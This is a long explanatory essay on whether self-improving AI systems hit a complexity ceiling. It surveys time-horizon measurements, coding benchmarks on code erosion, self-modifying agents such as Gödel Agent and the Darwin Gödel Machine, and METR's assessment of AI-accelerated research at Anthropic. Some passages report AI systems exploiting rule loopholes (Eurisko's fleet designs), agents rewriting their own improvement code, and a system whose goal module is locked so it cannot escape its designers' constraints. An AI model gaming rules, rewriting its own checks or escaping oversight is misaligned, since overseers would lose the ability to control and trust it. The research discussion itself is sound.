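To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays people with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. It reflects how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

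METR presented its newest evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. So far there is no sign of a ceiling, although growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first.

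According to the rest of METR's title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the tasks are no longer hard enough for the models. Most tasks in the original collection took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do.

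Longer tasks are expensive to make because people have to do them too. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 160 hours each, with three people attempting each one, the attempts would take 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work for one person. By the time the results were ready, those tasks might also be too easy for the latest models.

The human completion times are also uncertain, which makes the individual horizons less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

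Equal steps on this scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models could seem to improve faster or slower as they crossed such a range of task lengths, even if their ability was improving steadily.

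METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work because they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. In the June test, Mythos 5 sometimes misinterpreted subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. For the November update, METR had models design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

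Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes a very large difference. He estimates from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 should have completed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. This is 133 times the figure OpenAI gives for work inside the company and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were only about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that real work includes impossible tasks. A few of those would greatly shorten a horizon at 80% success, because a model may fail only one task in five. But even if the true gap is much smaller, a horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to the most complex job a company could give a model.

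### Agents that extend their own code

In most of these tests, each task starts from scratch, but a system that improves itself has to build on its own earlier work, including its bad decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of work with 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent gets a new specification and has to extend the program it has already written.

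In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches code. At first the tool only has to search Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, searches by the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally three further languages. An agent that writes its first version for Python alone may have to rewrite much of the program twice. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design. It never sees the tests, and it starts each checkpoint with the code but no record of the earlier conversation.

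None of the 15 agents got through a whole problem without failing a test. The best one used GPT 5.5 and passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, or 29 out of 196. This strict score requires a program to pass every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones, so one uncorrected mistake can make it fail every later checkpoint. If only the current checkpoint's tests count, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1%. If only the tests of the main functions count, it passed 66.8%. Its programs usually did most of what the specification required, but rarely all of it.

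Results got worse as the programs grew. Averaged over the agents, the share of checkpoints where the main functions worked fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. The limit argument predicts this, though the later specifications may also have been harder regardless of program size.

Orlanski and colleagues measured the code's cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a function, a named block of code that does one job. It equals the number of branching points plus one. If a function adds a charge for parcels going abroad and another for parcels over five kilograms, it has two branching points and a complexity of 3. With ten such branching points, the complexity is only 11, but a tester may have 1,024 combinations to consider.

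They then gave each function a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Structural erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Here is an invented program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 12 |

Only A has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72/100, or 0.72. Suppose the next feature needs three more branches. If the agent adds them and 13 lines to A, A's mass rises to 15 × 7 = 105 and erosion rises to 105/133, or 0.79. If the agent instead writes a new 16-line function with a complexity of 4, erosion falls to 72/116, or 0.62.

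The agents usually did the former. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 extended its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, repeating nearly the same code for each of seven options. Orlanski and colleagues also measured verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated, and compared the agents' programs with 473 Python projects written mostly by people.

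| | Verbosity | Erosion | Typical rise in erosion per step | Histories in which erosion rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.026 | 77% |
| Human projects | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.005 | 53% |

The last two columns are hard to compare fairly because a step for an agent is a new set of features, while a step for a human project is the gap between two saved changes in a sample of up to 30. A saved change can be as small as a corrected typo. People had also chosen to publish the human projects and had often maintained them for years. But the difference in the first two columns is large, and only 18 of the 473 projects were as verbose as the average agent's program.

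The researchers told the agents only to solve the problem, so these results show the agents' default behavior, not the best they can do. When the researchers told them to avoid common kinds of bad code, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code started out cleaner and then deteriorated about as fast as before. Lehman had observed the same tendency in software written by people: complexity rises unless somebody works to reduce it.

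### Feedback about complexity

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents measurements of the complexity of their code. Whenever an agent changed some code, a program measured the changed functions and sent the agent a list of those with a complexity above 6, which it could simplify before continuing. Other agents received the same general advice about writing clean code, equally often, but no measurements, so the comparison separates the effect of the measurements from the effect of being reminded.

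They tested four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems:

| Model | Erosion with reminder only | Erosion with complexity report | Final tests passed with reminder only | Change with complexity report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.002 | 77.8% | +1.9 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.001 | 76.0% | −1.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.001 | 67.3% | +1.5 points |
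| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.004 | 73.3% | 0.0 points |

The reports removed nearly all the erosion, keeping it close to zero at every checkpoint. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the reminder alone had already removed most of it. The messages added for the reports made up only about 1% of the text the models processed.

Part of this improvement comes from how erosion is measured. In the invented program above, an agent could split function A, with its 11 branches, into two functions with complexities of 7 and 6. Erosion would drop from 0.72 to zero, even though the program would have just as many branches. To check for this, Chapados and colleagues remeasured the programs, counting each function with only one caller as part of that caller. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. But the total number of branches in those models' programs fell by 14% to 21%, so the agents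 had also simplified the code. Splitting can also be useful if the new functions make sense separately. Of the 20 largest reductions that the researchers examined by hand, 17 had divided the code into clearly named parts that a programmer could test.

Simpler code didn't lead to more correct programs. Averaged over the four models, the complexity reports raised the share of tests passed by 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +1.8). When the agents also received reports on which lines their own tests had missed, the share fell by 1.7 points, and one analysis suggested that this small loss was real. In another benchmark, where agents rebuild existing Python libraries, the combined reports reduced erosion less and may have improved correctness slightly, but the evidence was again unclear.

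Chapados and colleagues partly explain this by saying that pass rates on SlopCodeBench are "near saturation", which would leave little room for improvement. Their figures don't really support this, because the programs still failed between 22% and 33% of the tests. The figures also don't show that newer models have overcome the difficulties Orlanski and colleagues found, because the two scores measure different things. Chapados and colleagues counted the fraction of tests that the final program passed, while the earlier strict score gave credit only for checkpoints where every test passed, so an agent that passes 97 out of 100 tests at every checkpoint would score 97% by the first method and zero by the second.

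A more convincing explanation is that many failures have little to do with complexity. An agent can misread a specification or forget an unusual case even in a very simple function. Problems with three to eight checkpoints may also be too short for bad structure to do much harm. Chapados and colleagues expect structure to matter more in programs with millions of lines.

In the earlier experiment, agents kept making their programs more tangled, and better instructions mostly delayed this. In the later one, a simple tool that counts branches almost stopped it without further training. The later experiment used newer models, but with only the reminder, GPT-6 Luna's code was about as eroded as that of the earlier agents. How well these agents could keep their programs structured therefore depended on their tools as well as on the models, and the tools were easy to improve.

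No one yet knows whether the limit on working programs would move in the same way. Chapados and colleagues propose a benchmark with new specifications and long sequences of changes. It would compare the cost and correctness of each change with and without feedback. If complexity is what eventually stops agents from extending their own work, those without feedback should get stuck first.

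## Programs built to improve themselves

The agents in those coding tests extended programs that solved problems set by other people. A few researchers have instead built programs that edit their own rules, code or training. If the argument for a limit is right, some of these programs should have stalled because their own complexity had become more than they could manage.

### AM and Eurisko

In 1976, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and altered that code to get new concepts. For example, requiring both inputs to be the same turns code that multiplies two numbers into code that squares one. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose what to investigate and to judge whether the results were interesting.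 It could add concepts but failed to find powerful new heuristics for the new areas of mathematics it reached. Haase recalls in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but no automated super-mathematicians followed.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to make discoveries about heuristics as well as other subjects. This was much harder than he had expected. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that small changes to AM's code often produced useful mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. But each heuristic was a large block of Lisp code, and the same kinds of changes almost always ruined it. He therefore designed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as the conditions for using it and the actions to take. Changing one part then usually produced another meaningful heuristic. On this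 account, AM stopped making progress because of how it represented its knowledge, not because it had grown too large.

Eurisko could change its concepts, its heuristics, the kinds of labelled parts that made these up, and the code that controlled what it did next. Changes to that control code "always resulted in bugs", which Lenat blamed on the program's poor grasp of programming and learning.

Eurisko did best at a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. It evaluated its designs by simulating battles under the tournament's rules. The game's designers had calculated that about 20 huge ships would be best, and most players brought fleets like that. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles, and it won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a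 very different fleet.

Much of this success came from loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat also reviewed the results about every twelve hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

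In 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. Eleven were useful new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to the areas it was working in. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had left little to find there.

The difference in evaluators may matter as much. A simulated battle shows which fleet is better, but no simple test shows whether a mathematical concept is worth having. *The Nature of Heuristics*, another report on the project, calls the ability to observe results the tightest constraint on automated discovery, and counts mathematics among the most observable fields, along with programming and games. But checking a conjecture on many examples doesn't show whether it matters.

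### Agents that rewrite their own code

Two programs named after Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine test their changes instead of proving that they will help.

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model access to the program that was running it. During a run, the model could rewrite any of this code, including the part that looked for improvements, but it could not change its own weights. Scores on practice problems showed whether a change had helped. Each attempt lasted up to 30 rounds.

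Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Their system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
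3. The agent adds the feature to its own code.
4. The system tests the new version on programming problems and archives it if it can still edit code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the model's weights or the rules for choosing from the archive. Both programs improved, though by very different amounts on different tests:

| Program | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | Maths problems in several languages | 28.0% | 64.2% |
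| Gödel Agent | Questions on many academic subjects | 65.4% | 70.9% |
| Gödel Agent | Graduate-level science | 29.2% | 34.9% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench (fixing existing software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The SWE-bench gain may be somewhat overstated, because the problems used to measure it were also used to help choose the winning version. On Polyglot, the winner scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used to help choose it, but 30.7% on the full set.

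The changes were ordinary software engineering. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and its gains tapered off quickly. The comparison supports the reply to the limit argument, because agents that had become better at programming also found more improvements.

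The two abilities are only loosely linked, though, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it along with Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed.

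Programs with this much freedom can damage themselves. Gödel Agent attempted the maths problems 100 times. Its performance fell temporarily in 92 attempts and ended below its starting point in 14. Four attempts stopped unexpectedly, which typically happened when the agent changed the code it used to improve itself.

Yin and colleagues warn that an agent that grows more complex may need "exponentially more intelligence to understand itself". This is Yampolskiy's Munchausen obstacle, and they say that nobody has thoroughly explored where it would begin. Their own agent seems to have stalled for a different reason. On the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, agents that started with weak methods improved the most but didn't overtake one that started with a strong published method. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the language model. But in one run,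 the agent stopped using the language model after six failed attempts and wrote an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle. A plateau that looks like a limit of the whole system can therefore be a limit of one method.

### Training a model without human help

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that does change a model's weights. It ran post-training, the training that follows the main run on huge amounts of text, for a model with 30 billion parameters. In each round, one agent repeated the standard recipe to measure random variation, while seven others tried different changes to the training data or method. Another agent then read the results and wrote instructions for the next round. No person intervened during the four rounds, which took several weeks.

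The system had two evaluators, an internal test and the public leaderboard of a competition in solving reasoning puzzles.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score put it eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87.

In the third round, the agents raised the internal score to a record, mostly by training on equation puzzles, the model's weakest area. Accuracy on those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When the agents gave the puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score didn't get worse. The system concluded that its internal test had become misleading and, for the fourth round, requested changes that might lower the internal score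 while raising the leaderboard score.

The system did correct its own evaluator, but people had prepared it to do so. Its fixed instructions already required it to treat the leaderboard score as decisive and to track the gap between that score and its internal one. Without the leaderboard, the internal scores would have looked like a breakthrough. The evidence is also thin, since Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once and the last gain was only 0.01. The system consulted the leaderboard every round, so some of its progress may be specific to that test.

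The process wasn't recursive either. Every round started from the same base model, and the newly trained models didn't do the research in the next round. In an earlier design, specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work. It failed because unnoticed variations accumulated along with the intended changes. The limit argument predicts a similar difficulty. Shi and colleagues avoided it by starting afresh each time and carrying forward only the lessons.

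### Gains follow the evaluator

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. Proof checkers come first, followed by tests that run a program, then AI models trained or instructed to act as judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. They find the strongest self-improvement with evaluators near the top of this ranking, but call this a "qualitative pattern", not a measured law.

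The pattern could have another cause. Mathematics and programming have plenty of training material as well as reliable evaluators, and models might improve more there for that reason. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that is better evidence, because the tasks stayed the same. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly just reworded what they had. Adding a single outside check in the third round helped them make progress again.

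A reliable evaluator isn't enough, though. In another study in the survey, a model trained on programming tasks with a pass-or-fail test. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The test was measuring the right thing, so the cause was apparently the training process.

Designers usually prevent the system from changing its evaluator. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that started from a small program and learned to converse with people by observing them. It adds and removes parts of itself according to how well they perform, but it can't rewrite the part that manages its goals, because doing so might let it escape its designers' constraints.

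A fixed test becomes less useful as the system improves. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 program described in Chen and colleagues' survey, therefore lets its evaluators change along with its agents. This helps only if the evaluators and agents have different weaknesses. For example, when a model's reward depends on its own confidence, training tends to reinforce the mistakes it is most confident about.

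### Testing the explanations for each plateau

Complexity is only one possible reason a self-improving program might plateau. Its evaluator may be too weak, it may run out of computing power, or fixed model weights may limit what better code can achieve.

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, tried to separate some of these causes. They used two small models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, that plan trips. A larger model, Kimi K3, proposed changes to each small model's scaffold of tools and instructions, and a program scored the resulting plans from 0 to 1. Tian and colleagues then trained the small models on their own best attempts. These are the scores on 72 tasks that played no part in choosing the changes:

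| Model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original weights | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 4 billion, after training | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 9 billion, original weights | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 9 billion, after training | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Changing the scaffold mostly fixed failures such as repeating the same action. It didn't reduce the share of attempts that ended in a finished but poor plan. For the smaller model, that share rose from 10% to 28% on the practice tasks, because attempts that used to get stuck now reached the end.

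Fixed weights limited the smaller model, since training raised its score even with the improved scaffold. For the larger model, either training or the improved scaffold was enough to reach about 0.45, and combining them didn't help further. So fixed weights can't fully explain its plateau, although a more thorough form of training did add about 0.04 with the original scaffold.

Tian and colleagues mainly blame the reports that Kimi K3 received. The scoring program recorded why plans failed, but the reports never summarised those reasons. For example, the larger model submitted several drafts of a plan in about a quarter of its attempts, and no change to the scaffold reduced that. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because they saw no clear gain when they included the reasons for failure in a run with another model.

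The Darwin Gödel Machine's best version scored 50.0% on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used throughout the run, and the same code scored 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original agent scored only 19.0% with the newer model, no better than with the old one. Better weights therefore helped only in combination with better code. Similarly, Gödel Agent's score on the maths problems rose from 64.2% to 90.6% when Yin and colleagues lifted its restrictions, mainly because it began using stronger models for help. These comparisons measure how well the agents solved problems, but they do not show whether the agents could have kept improving themselves.

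Computing power is harder to judge. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench stopped after about two weeks because the experiment ended, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have brought further gains. The survey includes a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computing power to answer questions. The best gained 7.1 percentage points and used about 20 times the computing power. More computing power alone may therefore bring little improvement.

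A shortage of computing power can also make an evaluator weak. Scores vary by chance, so the version that comes first is often partly lucky. If the random error in each score has a typical size s, then choosing the best of K versions overstates its quality on average by at most

s × √(2 ln K)

In the trip-planning experiment, s was 0.023 for a single run through the practice tasks. With 30 versions, the overstatement could be as large as 0.06, which is larger than many real improvements. Averaging four runs halves the overstatement but takes four times as much computing. As improvements get smaller, a system needs more tests to find them.

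The evidence that complexity causes plateaus is the weakest. Eurisko's changes to its control code failed because the program didn't understand what it was changing, but Lenat doesn't report that such changes worked while the program was small and failed as it grew. The scaffolds in the newer experiments were far smaller than programs that language models can already edit. If complexity caused a plateau, changes should fail more often as an agent's code grows, even with the same model, tests and computing power, and simplifying the code without changing what it does should let improvement resume. None of these studies reports such a test, so complexity may still become the obstacle in larger systems.

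### Loops without outside input

The AI researcher Tom Schaul has asked how far a system could get with no outside input at all. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, he argues that such a system can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

- Its feedback is informative enough and rewards the right thing.
- Its experience covers a broad enough range of situations.
- It has enough capacity, such as memory and computing power.

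AlphaZero comes close to meeting all three for Go. The rules determine who has won, self-play keeps producing new positions, and its network is large enough to learn from them. But self-play can still miss some kinds of position. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that human amateurs could beat, but that defeated KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned mostly from self-play, by steering it into unusual positions.

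A complexity ceiling would fall under Schaul's third condition. His argument doesn't settle whether a real system would have enough capacity, and most failures in the survey involve the first two conditions.

Hector Zenil's result is more pessimistic. It concerns models that train on their own output. If the share of information from outside shrinks towards zero over the rounds, the output loses variety and random errors grow. Suppose each model learns how often to use words from 1,000 words written by the previous one, and that a certain word should appear once in a thousand. The chance that it doesn't appear at all is

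0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a word is missing from the 1,000 words used to train the next model, neither that model nor any later one can use it. But if 100 of the 1,000 words always come from real text, a lost word will return after about ten rounds on average. Zenil's assumptions don't hold for a system that receives a constant share of outside information, even a small one.

Most of the systems described here fall outside the conditions of Zenil's result. Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine don't train on their own output, and they face tests that people wrote. A-Evolve-Training consulted a public leaderboard in every round. AlphaZero learns entirely from its own games, but the rules decide who won, so it can't confirm its own mistakes. The result is more relevant to a language model that writes and judges its own training examples with no independent check. Developers can avoid this by adding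 real data or outside tests, though Chen and colleagues note that nobody has established how little would be enough.

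## AI speeding up AI research in the laboratories

The self-improving programs in those experiments ran for days or weeks on models that other people had built. The companies that build the models run a much larger loop, in which their staff use each new model to write code and run experiments for the next one. If this loop were close to a complexity ceiling, progress should be slowing as the models and the software around them get more complicated.

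### Anthropic's figures

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in mind at once. This is an example of AI helping a company past a human limit, although making 800 fixes is not the same as making one change that is 800 times as complicated.

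Anthropic also gives every new model the same test. The model gets code that trains a small AI model, and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that real training runs wouldn't speed up this much, since the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The test also has an excellent evaluator (a clock and a set of checks), and self-improving programs tend to do best when they have one.

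Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With so few moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points.

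In all of these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of case were equally common, a model that scored 64% on the first and 20% on the second would win about 42% of the time overall. The improvement is evidence that the models' judgement is getting better, but it doesn't show that they already choose better than researchers do.

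Agents have also run one open-ended project almost alone. They studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

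### From lines of code to research

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it does mean. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps only with code. In a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, total output then rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This assumes that researchers can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments, by writing more code. Kwa measures how easily they can do this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, and finds that it hardly matters:

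| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will shift most of their time to that work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of their time. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour would be enough to produce the same amount of code.

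If σ were 0, research would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even infinitely fast coding would free only half of a researcher's time, at most doubling the other work they could do and the code they would need. An eightfold increase in code would be impossible, so other work can't be a strict bottleneck if the extra code is useful.

That condition matters because AI may need more lines of code to do the same job. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4. With a further allowance for AI helping less with the most important code, the overall speed-up is between 1.84 and 2.08 times.

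People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People may also write more code than their research needs because writing it with AI can be fun. Kwa's central estimate, after weighing all this, is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

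Research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress rises as the 0.55th power of researchers' speed if computing power stays the same:

2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.66

So eight times as much code might mean progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even that may be too high, since Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up in researchers' work at about 1.55, which by the same formula means progress 1.27 times as fast. The title refers to a poll in which 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate of four times their usual output, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Self-reports like this are unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

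### METR's assessment

A direct measurement of progress avoids many of these assumptions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes one that METR made with unusual access to Anthropic's records. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

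The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
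| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

In one year, Anthropic made 1.9 times as much progress as it would have at its earlier pace. Drawing on this and other evidence, METR judged that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The trend looks like continuing acceleration because of internal models, which outsiders can't test.

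METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models. A better kind of model can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

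*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is the finding most relevant to whether there is a ceiling. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell which ones METR considered or how close any of them came to preventing further acceleration.

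METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, and says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most here.

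An earlier case suggests why outside access is still worth having. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used one of the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

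### What a doubling of pace says about a ceiling

METR's result is good evidence that Anthropic, with its staff and models working together, hadn't reached a ceiling by October 2026. Its progress sped up while its models and software became more complicated. Every figure in METR's range is above 1, so even the most pessimistic analysis shows no slowdown. The result also surprised close observers. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

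Faster progress is much weaker evidence of where a ceiling might be, because it can bring a company to the ceiling sooner without raising it. Suppose that scores on an index could rise only 60 more points before the work became too complicated. A company that gained 15 points a year would get there in four years, and one that gained 30 would get there in two. Until it reached the ceiling, the faster company's records would look better in every way.

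The doubling could also be temporary. If AI makes researchers ten times faster and then stops getting better at helping them, progress will jump, then slow as they use up the easier ideas. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish this from self-reinforcing acceleration.

People were also still essential. METR reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". So the result doesn't test whether an AI system can understand its own design well enough to improve it without people. Scores on well-specified tasks measure a successor's abilities but not whether anyone can predict or control it.

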